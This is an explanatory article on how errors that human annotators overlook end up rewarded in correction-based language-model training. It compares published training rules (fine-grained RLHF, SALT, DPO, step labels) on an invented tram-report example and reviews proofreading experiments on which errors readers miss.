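# How errors that annotators miss become approved behaviour in training on human corrections

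## How human corrections become training signals

Correction-based training improves a language model using the marks and edits that people make on its output. An annotator, who may be a paid worker or a user tidying a draft, flags or fixes whatever looks wrong, and developers then train the model to produce less of the flagged text. Developers must also decide how to treat the text that the annotator left alone, and they often treat it as correct. An error that the annotator missed then goes into training with the same label as a good sentence. How much damage this does depends on which errors people miss and how the training method uses unmarked text.

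### Tokens and probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write in essentially this form:

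P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the answer in order.

Suppose a model has just produced "Shop takings rose over the next two years" and gives a probability of 0.5 to a full stop, 0.3 to the word "because" and 0.2 to everything else. Training changes the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine these probabilities. A training step that raises "because" from 0.3 to 0.4 has to take 0.1 from the other tokens, since the total is always 1, and some of that will probably come from the full stop. The same parameters produce all the model's other text, so the effect spreads beyond this sentence. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) points out that raising the probability of one response tends to raise that of similar ones. If training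 makes "because" more likely after enough sentences about rising shop takings, the word will tend to become more likely after sentences about rising rents too.

The simplest kind of training uses a likelihood loss, which raises the probability of each token in a text. An unlikelihood loss lowers those probabilities instead.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A second kind of training uses scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method of that name (RLHF) in three steps. Developers first train the model to answer questions by imitating good answers. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people to choose between two answers to the same prompt, and use these choices to train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Finally, the original model generates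 new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty for drifting from the starting point limits how much the scores can change the model.

Developers use a reward model because human ratings are "costly, slow, and inconsistent" (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). According to Lambert, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. Nobody has to read the answers that the model generates during reinforcement learning. If the annotators systematically overlooked some kind of error, the reward model can fail to penalise it in every answer it scores.

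### One score, or a label for every span

In ordinary RLHF, the whole answer gets one score. When one sentence out of ten is false, the low score applies to all ten, and the algorithm needs many examples to learn which kind of sentence lowered it. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) instead asked workers to mark the spans of a model's answers that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and the spans that stated wrong or unverifiable facts. They handled missing information separately, for the answer as a whole. They then split each answer into sentences, or into smaller pieces at commas and semicolons for the irrelevance labels. Each piece got the label "has error" if a marked span overlapped it and "no error" otherwise. Reward models trained on these labels gave +1 for each piece they classified as free of error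 and −1 for every other piece.

Human judges rated the model trained on the denser labels better than one trained with ordinary RLHF in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. The overall margin was thin, but the gain in factual accuracy was clearer. Workers needed about six minutes per question whether they wrote the denser labels or compared whole answers, because comparing long answers is also slow.

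Under dense labelling, an annotator who overlooks a false sentence approves it by labelling it "no error". When the annotator gives only a single score for the whole answer, the same oversight makes that score somewhat too high, but the sentence itself gets no label.

Asking annotators to mark good passages as well as bad ones may yield few positive labels. In data from CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators could highlight anything they liked or disliked in 277 model responses. They made 1,303 dislike marks and 145 like marks, about 4.7 and 0.5 per response. A developer who wants plenty of labelled good text will then be tempted to treat unmarked text as good.

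Edits also yield dense data, because comparing the two versions shows which words a person changed and which they kept. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies people who rewrite an assistant's drafts for their own use. It scores each draft by how much the user changed. If the user changed nothing, the draft is recorded as having an "empty edit" and scores zero, the best possible result.

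### Four outcomes for a span

An invented example will make the possibilities concrete. A town council publishes a report on its new tram line. According to the report, the line opened in May 2014, has twelve stops and proved popular with passengers, and shop takings in the centre rose over the following two years. The report offers no explanation for the rise. A user asks an assistant for a summary and gets this:

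> The tram line opened in May 2015. It has twelve stops. Passengers recieved it well. Shop takings in the centre rose over the next two years because the tram brought in new customers.

The annotator changes "2015" to "2014" and "recieved" to "received", and leaves the rest. The answer had three errors: a wrong date, a misspelling and a causal claim without support in the source. Two of them are gone. Taking each sentence as one span, the result looks like this:

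| | Annotator marks or changes it | Annotator leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The span contains an error** | Error marked: the date, the misspelling | Error missed: the causal claim |
| **The span is correct** | Correct text flagged: none here | Correct text left alone: the twelve stops |

Two rates summarise such a table once an annotator has worked through many answers. The detection rate, d, is the share of real errors that annotators mark. The false-flag rate, f, is the share of correct spans that they mark as errors. In the tram answer, d is 2/3 and f is 0, though one correct sentence is too few to estimate f reliably.

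It makes more sense to give d separately for each type of error. Suppose annotators catch 90% of misspellings but only 30% of unsupported causal claims (invented figures again). If the two types are equally common, the pooled detection rate is 60%. If 90% of errors are misspellings, the pooled rate rises to 84%, even though annotators still catch only 30% of the causal claims.

Because d counts only marks, an error that the annotator saw and let stand lowers it as much as one that escaped notice, although only the unnoticed one is a missed error in the strict sense. Computing d also requires knowing where the real errors are, and comparing annotators with each other does not establish that. When CH-Wang and colleagues had all their annotators mark the same 100 items, agreement on the exact spans was negligible. Wu and colleagues also found low agreement on where an error begins and ends,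 but reasonably high agreement on whether a sentence contains a factual error, so they labelled whole sentences. A small drawback of labelling whole sentences is that, in the tram answer, "The tram line opened in May" gets the same error label as the wrong year.

### Why an annotator stays silent

An annotator can leave a sentence unmarked for four reasons. They may have read it and judged it correct, as presumably happened with the twelve stops. They may have read the sentence about shop takings just as carefully and missed the error. They may have skimmed that sentence because they had already found two mistakes and begun to feel that the job was done. Or they may have noticed that the report gives no reason for the rise, but decided this was not worth fixing because the explanation sounded plausible and they would have had to rewrite the sentence. All four cases appear in the training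 data as an unmarked sentence.

Deliberate omission is common enough that researchers allow for it. CH-Wang and colleagues did not ask their annotators to label every good and bad feature of a response. They therefore do not treat low agreement on spans as real disagreement, since an annotator might well agree with a colleague's mark that they had not bothered to make. Misra and colleagues allow for users who only partly improve a draft, so that even the edited version is far from the best one. Wu and colleagues created some gaps in their labels themselves by telling workers not to check a span for factual errors once they had marked it as irrelevant. Because they knew where these gaps were, they could leave the affected sentences out of the training for factual errors. Developers can seldom do that, because they usually don't know why an annotator left something unmarked.

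In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 online workers as they read a model's responses to 1,336 questions. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. They wanted to predict preferences, but records of this kind could also show that nobody looked at a paragraph. The records would be much less useful for telling whether an annotator correctly judged a sentence to be fine or missed an error in it, because the annotator reads the sentence either way and, if asked afterwards, would say it was fine.

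The same ambiguity arises when people train software agents through live feedback. Taylor, Littman and colleagues observed that human trainers follow different strategies, so a lack of feedback can mean that an action was correct or incorrect, depending on the trainer. An agent that interprets this silence accurately can learn significantly faster. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers changed what a trainer's silence meant by changing the instructions.

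Research on language models has treated a lack of correction both as a sign of approval and as a sign of poor work. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), the prompt for classifying users' reactions lists moving on to the next stage as a sign of positive feedback. *HelpSteer3* (2025), which trains a model to tell good edits from unsatisfactory ones, counts an edit that copies the original as unsatisfactory. Each interpretation makes sense for its purpose, since an editor who is given written feedback to act on and changes nothing has not done the task. But both are general assumptions about what a lack of correction means, and a developer can't use either to work out why this particular annotator left the sentence about shop takings unchanged.

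### Two senses of "endorsed"

Training on the corrected tram summary could endorse the causal claim in two senses. It could make the claim more probable than it was before, or the training signal could rank the claim above the correct alternative, which here is a sentence that stops at "two years". A method can produce one effect without the other.

Misra and colleagues describe two ways to train on an edit. A developer can fine-tune the model on the edited text, which raises the probability of everything in it, including "because the tram brought in new customers". This endorses the error in the sense of making it more probable, although nobody weighed it against the correct version. Alternatively, the developer can form a contrastive pair and train the model to prefer the edited summary to the original. Both versions contain the causal claim, so its contribution to the comparison largely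 cancels out. It would cancel exactly if the text before it were identical, but the date and the spelling have changed. The model therefore learns something about the change of date between 2014 and 2015, but almost nothing about shop takings.

Developers often combine the two. CH-Wang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a model on the final revisions, then ran preference training on revised answers. In a combination like this, the fine-tuning makes the model more likely to repeat any fault that survives the revision, whatever effect the comparison has.

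The error wins a comparison only if annotators do more than overlook it. An annotator choosing between two summaries might pick the one with the causal claim because it feels more complete. Another might flag the bare statement about takings as inadequate and write the explanation in. If annotators only overlook the error, +1 and −1 labels produce a tie, because the unsupported sentence and its correct counterpart both receive +1. The wrong version scores higher on average only if annotators flag the correct version more often than the wrong one.

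A text can also win the comparison and still become less probable. This happens with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model. DPO widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected text, and Lambert notes that both probabilities may fall as long as the rejected one falls further. Razin and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

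They traced the effect to pairs whose two texts have similar internal representations in the model. This is a particular concern for correction data, where the two versions may differ by a single digit. CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO training on their step-by-step revisions could degenerate catastrophically, and they used a different loss for those pairs.

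## What published training methods do with unmarked text

In the tram summary, the annotator fixed the date and the misspelling but missed the claim that the tram caused shop takings to rise. What the model learns about that claim depends on the training rule. Some published rules make the claim more probable or reward the model for producing it. Others barely change its probability, and one has no effect on it only because the wrong date comes earlier in the text.

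Most of these rules date from 2023 and 2024, and later methods reuse many of them, often with a model replacing the annotator. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), developers of fine-grained rewards take their labels from people, from a strong language model that edits or criticises the answer, or from a single verdict on the whole answer.

### A reward for every unmarked piece

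Fine-Grained RLHF (Wu et al., 2023) rewards unmarked text most directly, because a sentence with no marked span is labelled "no error". For factual errors, a sentence earns +0.5 if the reward model predicts "no error" and −0.5 otherwise, which is a reward of ±1 multiplied by a weight of 0.5. A separate reward for relevance has a weight of 0.3.

Their instructions to workers decide how the tram summary fares. A statement that appears in none of the source passages counted as an "unverifiable fact", so the causal claim is an error by their definition. The instructions also told workers to ignore minor typos, so a worker would have let "recieved" stand on purpose. If the worker catches only the date, and the reward model reproduces the worker's labels, the factual rewards are:

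| Sentence | Reward | Reward if the worker had caught the causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| The tram line opened in May 2015. | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| It has twelve stops. | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Passengers recieved it well. | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Shop takings rose because the tram brought in new customers. | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | +1.0 | 0.0 |

How far misses shift the average reward depends on how often workers catch such claims and how often they flag sound ones.

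This reward model was trained on 1,600 sentences labelled "has error" and 3,411 labelled "no error", and it matched the workers' labels 77.8% of the time on answers held back from training. Many of its mistakes were on sentences that heavily reworded the source. But if the model correctly flagged an error that a worker had missed, this test would count that as a mistake.

Wu and colleagues could leave out the sentences they had told workers not to fact-check, because those sentences carry another mark that software can find. When a worker checks a sentence but misses an error, nothing in the data marks the miss, so the sentence goes into training as "no error".

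They also removed irrelevance spans shorter than five words before building the training set, because they thought these carried little information or came from overly strict workers. Removing a span turned a flagged piece of text into an approved one, unless another mark overlapped the same piece.

The workers who annotated the training data also marked errors in the trained models' answers to 200 test questions, using the same protocol, so the human evaluation misses the same kinds of error. Suppose workers catch 90% of wrong dates and 30% of unsupported causal claims, and a model starts with ten of each per hundred sentences. They will mark about twelve errors. If training leaves two wrong dates and eighteen unsupported causal claims, they will mark about seven. The measured error rate has dropped by 40%, although the model makes as many errors as before. Nothing suggests that this happened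 in the experiment, and the workers were a careful group of 15, whom the researchers chose after reviewing about 70 qualification tests. But neither the human evaluation nor the automatic scores, which came from the same reward models, could have revealed it.

### Fine-tuning on the corrected text

The simplest rule needs no marks at all. A developer takes the corrected text y′ and minimises the likelihood loss over all its tokens:

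loss = −Σ log p(y′ₜ | x, y′₁ … y′ₜ₋₁)

Every token has the same weight, whether the annotator wrote it, approved it or never looked at it. The annotator supplied two of the 33 words in the corrected tram summary. The causal claim, from "because" to "customers", is seven words long.

The relative effect of the seven words and the two depends on how probable the model found each word, as well as on their number. With the usual way of computing token probabilities, a training step raises a token's underlying score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so less probable tokens get a stronger push. If the model gave "2014" a probability of 0.05, that factor is 0.95. For "because", which had a probability of 0.3 in the earlier example, it is 0.7. The words after "because" get a weaker push if they are easy to guess.

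Over many drafts, the errors that annotators catch become rarer, while the ones they miss stay about as common as before. Suppose people correct 100 summaries sampled from the model. Thirty continue with "because" after "two years", fifty stop there and twenty go on in some other way, and the annotators change none of these endings. The model that best fits the corrected texts gives "because" a probability of 0.3, the same as before training.

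The missed errors can still become more common. Many systems generate their drafts with settings that favour likely words, so a frequent error appears in the drafts more often than the model's probabilities would predict. Annotators may also object to some of the bare, correct endings. When a different system produced the drafts, fine-tuning can teach the model errors it seldom made before.

Better labels do not help if the loss does not use them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of training for coding agents, has human feedback that labels every token as positive, neutral or negative. Standard fine-tuning on the same data applies a uniform loss and uses none of this feedback.

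### Words that clinicians kept

Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, used both the draft and the corrected version. Their method, Sequence Alignment (un)Likelihood Training or SALT, lines up the two texts and sorts the words into kept and changed. For a token with probability p, the two losses are:

kept: −log p (likelihood loss)

changed or deleted by the editor: −log(1 − p) (unlikelihood loss)

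According to the written description, the method should also raise the probability of words the editor added, but the printed formula applies the unlikelihood loss to them.

In the tram summary, SALT lowers the likelihood of "2015" and "recieved" and raises the likelihood of "2014" and "received". The causal claim, which is the error the annotator missed, is the same in the draft and the corrected text. The likelihood loss covers kept words in both versions, so training raises the likelihood of the missed error twice, once in each version.

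A small model, T5-small, drafted clinical notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients, and doctors and scribes corrected the drafts in the course of their work. The dataset has 215 notes from ten physicians. Seventy of these, from seven physicians, supplied 1,279 training examples, each with a piece of conversation, a draft and its edited version.

Yao and colleagues call the text that editors kept "verified", which is too strong a word. They designed the editing screen for busy people to check and fix notes quickly, and they gave users no instructions about how to edit. Users changed 6.17% of the tokens on average, so almost 94% counted as verified, including any text that a physician only skimmed. An edit may correct an error or merely reflect a preference, as their ethics statement warns, and a decision to leave a sentence alone is at least as hard to interpret.

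Compared with plain fine-tuning on the edited notes, SALT raised word overlap with those notes from 57.77 to 58.39 (ROUGE-1, out of 100) and a score for matching medical concepts from 61.02 to 62.13. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in both cases. Mixing in older training data and applying the same losses to it gave a clearer gain, raising the scores to 60.43 and 63.44.

These scores reward similarity to the edited note, so a model that reproduces a missed error scores higher for it. Yao and colleagues also counted the words that editors had removed or kept. Compared with plain fine-tuning, SALT's output contained 5.4% fewer of the removed words and 2.9% more of the kept words. They regard both changes as improvements, which is probably right for most of the kept words. For privacy reasons, no people rated the new notes on this dataset.

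### Stopping at the first marked error

Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, trained translation models on errors that professional translators had marked. Their method, Training with Annotations, has three losses:

marked span: −|w| log(1 − p_span)

unmarked text before the first marked error: −log p

unmarked text after the first marked error: 0

Here p_span is the probability of the whole span, the product of its token probabilities. The weight w is 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, 1 for other minor errors and 5 for major ones. Penalising the span as a whole lets the model learn which part to avoid. If an annotator marks "May 2015", the model can lower the probability of "2015" and leave that of "May" unchanged.

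The reason for the zero is that once a translation contains an error, everything after it follows a beginning that the improved model should seldom write. Zhang and colleagues call this later text "off-trajectory" and argue that it is irrelevant at best and misleading at worst. This reason is unrelated to missed errors.

In the tram summary, the date is the first marked error. Training raises the probability of "The tram line opened in May", lowers the probability of "2015" and later of "recieved", and ignores all the other words, so it does not reinforce the causal claim. If the summary had opened with the sentence about shop takings, training would have made the causal claim more likely.

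Missing an early error can also cause later missed errors to be approved. If the annotator overlooks the date but catches the misspelling, the approved text includes "2015" and continues to the third sentence. If the annotator catches neither, the likelihood loss applies to the entire summary, including the causal claim. Annotators who miss more errors therefore tend to approve more text.

The training set contained about 28,000 English–German and 31,000 Chinese–English translations. Error tokens made up 11.0% of the average English–German translation and 13.6% of the average Chinese–English one. Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. MetricX and COMET are automatic quality scores. Lower is better for MetricX, and higher is better for COMET.

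| Training | German MetricX | German COMET | English MetricX | English COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.203 | 0.429 | 4.938 | 0.066 |
| Likelihood loss on everything, marked errors included | 3.573 | 0.481 | 4.253 | 0.255 |
| Likelihood loss on unmarked tokens only | 3.488 | 0.487 | 4.120 | 0.283 |
| Plus the penalty on marked spans | 3.325 | 0.495 | 4.088 | 0.284 |
| Plus ignoring unmarked text after the first marked error | 2.944 | 0.507 | 4.091 | 0.277 |

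Training on all the text, including the known errors, produced the largest improvement in both languages by both scores. The translations came from other systems that were better on average than the base model, so imitating them helped despite their errors. A model can improve overall while it learns to repeat errors, so a rising quality score is not evidence that the training text was free of errors.

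Removing the marked errors from the likelihood loss brought a further, smaller gain in both languages. This is evidence that training on errors does harm, but it doesn't measure the harm from missed errors, which stayed in the unmarked text.

Ignoring the text after the first marked error improved the German results a great deal but did not improve the English ones. That text presumably contained some missed errors, so part of the German gain may have come from no longer approving them. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the off-trajectory explanation, and neither accounts for the English result. The scores are also not fully independent of the annotators, because MetricX's training data included annotations from the same two years of translation contests. COMET's training data did not, and COMET ranks the German results in the same order.

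### Comparing a draft with its correction

When a model trains on a contrastive pair, text that appears in both versions largely cancels out. The DPO loss makes it possible to work out how much is left. Write g for the change that training has made to a token's log probability:

g(yₜ) = log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. The loss is:

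loss = −log σ(β × [Σ g over the corrected text − Σ g over the draft])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when training makes the corrected text more likely relative to the draft.

Both versions of the tram summary begin "The tram line opened in May". These words and everything before them are identical, so each g is added once and subtracted once, and the terms cancel, with no effect on the loss or the training step. An error that the annotator missed before the first edit therefore gets no approval from this comparison, whereas Training with Annotations approves unmarked text in that position.

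The words after the edit are the same in both versions, but they follow different dates. Suppose that training has moved the probability of "2014", the right date, from 0.2 to 0.4 and that of "2015", the wrong date, from 0.6 to 0.4. The date then contributes log(0.4/0.2) − log(0.4/0.6), or about 1.10, to the bracket. Suppose also that the probability of "because" began at 0.30 in both versions and is now 0.33 after the right date and 0.32 after the wrong one. It contributes log(0.33/0.32), or about 0.03. The missed error has little effect, but training still slightly favours making the claim more probable after the right date than after the wrong one.

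Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, applied the idea to models that describe images. Annotators rewrote invented or wrong details, and the researchers used each corrected description as the preferred version. The data covered 1,400 prompts, with an average of 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments per description. Invented objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, and wrong positions for 20.3%. The paper calls the corrected description "a factually optimal output", but this is true only if the annotator caught every error.

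They wanted corrected segments to count for more, so they replaced the plain sum of log probabilities with a weighted average:

score = (1/N) × [Σ log p over unchanged tokens + 5 × Σ log p over corrected tokens]

N = number of unchanged tokens + 5 × number of corrected tokens

This small change can bring back the approval of unmarked text. Counting words as tokens, each version of the tram summary has 31 unchanged words and two corrected ones, so N is 41 in both and the shared beginning still cancels out. If the annotator had instead only deleted the sentence about passengers, N would be 49 for the draft and 29 for the corrected version. Each shared word would then count for 1/29 on the preferred side and 1/49 on the other, a difference of 0.014 in its favour. Each deleted word would count for 5/49, or 0.102, against the draft. The seven words of the causal claim would together have about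 the same weight as one deleted word, and training would push the claim's probability upwards. A correction that makes the text longer has the opposite effect. Deletion is an obvious way to correct a description that mentions a non-existent chair, so its effect on unmarked text may matter in practice.

In a test where people marked the errors, the share of descriptions with at least one invented or wrong detail fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. Ordinary DPO reduced it to 57.5%, a difference of about three descriptions out of 146. A second test compared the objects the model mentioned with exhaustive lists of what each image contained, and the share fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. This reduction in invented objects is more convincing than results from human marking alone because the lists do not depend on what an annotator notices in the model's answer.

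CH-Wang and colleagues published a more elaborate version in December 2025. The model that had written the 277 responses revised them, working through the 1,303 disliked spans one at a time from left to right. Each revision forms a pair with the version just before it. For the tram summary, the first pair would differ in the date and the second in the spelling. The causal claim would appear in both versions in each pair, so its effect on training would largely cancel out.

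Before this preference training, however, they fine-tuned the model on the fully revised responses. That step applies the full likelihood loss to every fault that remained in them. Some faults will have survived because nobody had asked the annotators to mark everything. The revising model could have added others, because it was allowed to change text beyond the marked span and the automatic check on its revisions was based only on how much text had changed.

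Four people compared the resulting models' answers, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The model fine-tuned only on the revised responses scored 1377, against 1383 for the original model. Adding the step-by-step pairs raised the score to 1634, and adding pairs made from only the original and final versions instead raised it to 1612. The intervals are wide, with only 263 human comparisons. Still, fine-tuning on the revised responses, the step that approves unmarked text, seems to have contributed little by itself. A developer might be able to drop it and train on the pairs alone, but the experiment did not test this.

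### Labels for every reasoning step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) required explicit labels, so they did not have to infer approval from unmarked text. Workers rated each step of a model's solution to a mathematics problem as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, and the researchers used it to train a reward model that predicts the label of each step.

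An error that a worker misses still gets a positive label, but the worker has to choose that label. An unlabelled step has no effect on training. If each sentence in the tram summary were a step, a worker would mark the first sentence negative for its wrong date and stop, so the causal claim would never get a label. If the date had been right, the worker would have reached the claim and had to rate it. Having to choose may prompt a closer look, though a worker can also click "positive" repeatedly without much thought.

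Annotators can use the neutral label for steps they have doubts about. The researchers suggest it for steps that are "subtly misleading", among others. When they later used the reward model to rank solutions, they got the best results by counting neutral as positive, which meant treating doubtful steps as approved.

Lightman and colleagues also had two ways to notice careless work. First, workers had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions, and later batches contained more test questions. Second, the researchers selected solutions that had wrong final answers but that the current reward model rated highly. In the main phase of data collection, only 13.2% of solutions had correct final answers. A worker who approves every step of a solution with a wrong answer has almost certainly missed an error, and a developer can see this without knowing where the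 error is. Developers usually can't check work on prose summaries this way, because there is no final answer.

*AutoPRM* (2024), following earlier work by Uesato and colleagues, describes a less demanding step-by-step scheme in which annotators only point to the first significant error. The scheme labels every step before that error "correct" and every step after it "incorrect". If the annotator marked the date, this would penalise the causal claim by accident, along with the true sentence about the twelve stops. The scheme would label the wrong year correct if the annotator missed the date.

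Under the instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025), by contrast, a step counts as good only if it can be verified by common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference. A step that would take extensive effort to check is marked bad. The causal claim would probably be marked bad, since the council's report gives no reason for the rise. This rule protects against plausible errors, but it also rejects some true statements because they are hard to check.

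By 2026, models were supplying many step labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains systems that search for information before answering, using labels from the model QwQ-32B. When the researchers labelled 50 examples themselves, they agreed with the model on 84% of the steps. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that people corrected 46 of 450 automatic labels in a test set. Automatic labelling can cover every step, but when people check the labels, an error that both they and the model miss counts as agreement.

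*The Verification Horizon*, the study of coding agents, extends labelling to whole stretches of an agent's work. Besides reweighting the ordinary likelihood loss, it adapts KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. The adapted loss makes stretches labelled positive more likely and those labelled negative less likely. A neutral category lets developers avoid treating silence as approval, provided that they record an absence of comment as neutral.

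### Which rules reward silence

The table shows the result of applying each rule to the tram summary with the date and the misspelling marked. "Rewards" means that the rule gives a positive reward to unmarked text or makes it more probable.

| Rule | Treatment of unmarked text | Effect on the missed causal claim | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Grained RLHF (Wu and colleagues) | "No error" label, positive reward | +0.5 | Rewards |
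| Plain fine-tuning on the corrected text | Likelihood loss on every token | Raised | Rewards |
| SALT (Yao and colleagues) | Likelihood loss in both versions | Raised twice | Rewards |
| Training with Annotations (Zhang and colleagues) | Likelihood loss before the first marked error, none after | None, because the date comes first | Both |
| DPO on draft and correction | Cancels before the first edit, mostly cancels after | Close to none | Mostly ignores |
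| Weighted pairs (Yu and colleagues) | As DPO, but lengths affect the weights | Close to none here; raised if the edit is a deletion | Both |
| Fine-tuning, then step-by-step pairs (CH-Wang and colleagues) | Likelihood loss on the final revision, then mostly cancels | Raised, then close to none | Both |
| Explicit step labels (Lightman and colleagues) | No label, no loss | None, because labelling stops at the date | Ignores |
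| First-error labels (*AutoPRM*) | "Correct" before the first marked error, "incorrect" after | Penalised | Rewards before the error, penalises after |

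## Planted-error experiments: which kinds of error people miss

A training rule that rewards unmarked text does harm when annotators leave real errors unmarked, so it matters which errors they miss. Annotation data alone can't show this, so researchers plant errors at known places in a text, ask people to find them and count how many they miss. This gives the detection rate, d, for each type of error, and marks on the untouched text give the false-flag rate, f.

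Few of these experiments involved AI training. The readers were mostly students, journal reviewers and doctors, and their tasks ranged from skimming for bad grammar to judging a clinical trial. Only the contractors in an OpenAI study of code review were employed to annotate a model's output.

### Misspellings, grammar and meaning

Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023), in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, gave 211 Danish high-school students two texts to skim, which totalled about 1,500 words and contained 100 errors. The students had up to seven minutes per text and were told to read as fast as they could, underline any language error they noticed and avoid going back.

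The students found 54% of the errors. They caught 71% of the word-order errors, in which the verb came third in the sentence where Danish puts it second. They caught 59% of the wrong verb forms, 55% of the gender mismatches between a noun and its article or adjective, and only 33% of the misspellings. Individual students found between one and 92 errors.

False flags were rare. The students read about 321,000 words in total and underlined 2,565 correct ones, so f was below 1% per word. Most of the words they underlined were errors, but they missed nearly half of the errors.

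Misspellings may have come last, even though a misspelled word is wrong in any context, because these were everyday Danish misspellings, such as leaving out a silent letter. *Siste*, for example, sounds the same as the correct *sidste* ("last"). Søby and colleagues also cite a French study by Larigauderie and colleagues, in which typing slips such as *toujousr* for *toujours* attracted the most attention, followed by grammar errors and then misspellings that keep the sound of the word, such as *essentiellemment*. "Recieved", in the tram summary, also keeps the sound, so it may be easier to miss than it looks.

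The gap between 33% and 71% is only suggestive, because the types of error also differed in where they appeared in the sentence and in the text. For that reason, the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

*Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (Shafto, 2015) compared errors inside a single word with errors that show only when the reader puts several words together. The readers were 24 people aged about 20 and 24 aged about 71. One passage, about the mountain Kanchenjunga, had a spelling error ("graeter danger"), a grammar error (the snow "plaster itself" on the mountain) and an error of meaning (the snow is "never building up", where the argument needs "always"). Every word in the grammar and meaning errors is spelled correctly.

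The older readers did as well as the young ones on spelling but worse on grammar and meaning, especially in passages that were hard to understand. They had larger vocabularies, and a large vocabulary went with better proofreading in both age groups, so a lack of language knowledge doesn't explain the difference. Shafto's explanation is that errors that depend on context demand more attention, and older people have less to spare. If she is right, anything else that uses up annotators' attention should also make them miss more errors of meaning than of spelling, though her experiment tested only age and the difficulty of the passage.

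The older readers were also better at noticing spelling errors than at correcting them. An annotator who sees that a word is wrong but can't supply the right one may leave it, and the edit data will then record the word as approved.

Readers pay less attention to small grammatical words than to words that carry the content. In experiments that Søby and colleagues review, people read two nearly identical sentences in succession and judged whether anything had changed. They noticed changes to full verbs and demonstrative pronouns more often than changes to auxiliary verbs and articles. They also noticed more changes to words that the sentence put in focus. These experiments tested memory for a change, which isn't quite the same as noticing an error. Even so, the result is a concern for factual text, where an auxiliary can determine how strong a claim is. Changing "the tram may have brought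 in new customers" to "the tram has brought in new customers" turns a guess into an assertion, but alters only the kind of words that readers tend to miss.

### Readers see what they expect

E-Z Reader, an influential model of eye movements, partly explains how a reader can look straight at an error and miss it. As Søby and colleagues describe the model, the reader first checks whether a word's form is familiar, then starts preparing to move on to the next word, and only then retrieves the current word's sound and meaning and fits it into the sentence. The misspelling "posibility" can fail the familiarity check, but "eats" in place of "eat" passes because it is a real word, so the reader can catch that error only when fitting the word into the sentence. Readers often do this last step only thoroughly enough to keep going.

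The first check takes less time for a word that is common or predictable from the context, so the reader looks at it more briefly and has less chance of noticing an error in it. Søby and colleagues extend this idea to the errors themselves, arguing that a reader who often sees a particular mistake comes to expect it and is less likely to notice it. In 71 school essays they counted 1,099 spelling errors and only ten word-order errors of the kind they planted, and the students missed the spelling errors far more often. Among the grammar errors, too, frequency in the essays predicted detection in most of the conditions they tested.

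The results don't establish that frequency is the cause, however, because the mistakes Danes make most often tend to be the ones that sound right, such as *køre* ("drive") for *kører* ("drives"), which are pronounced the same. The model also doesn't explain why a reader catches an error one time and misses the same error another time.

Readers can also miss errors about things they know. In the Moses illusion, people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" often answer "two", though they know it was Noah. Moses fits the biblical setting closely enough that they don't notice the error.

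Expectations about a whole document can have the same effect. Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a note for science editors, the reviewers detected more errors in the version that reported no difference. They also rated the method higher in the version with the positive result, although the method was the same. Readers seem to check a text less strictly when they find its conclusion welcome or unsurprising.

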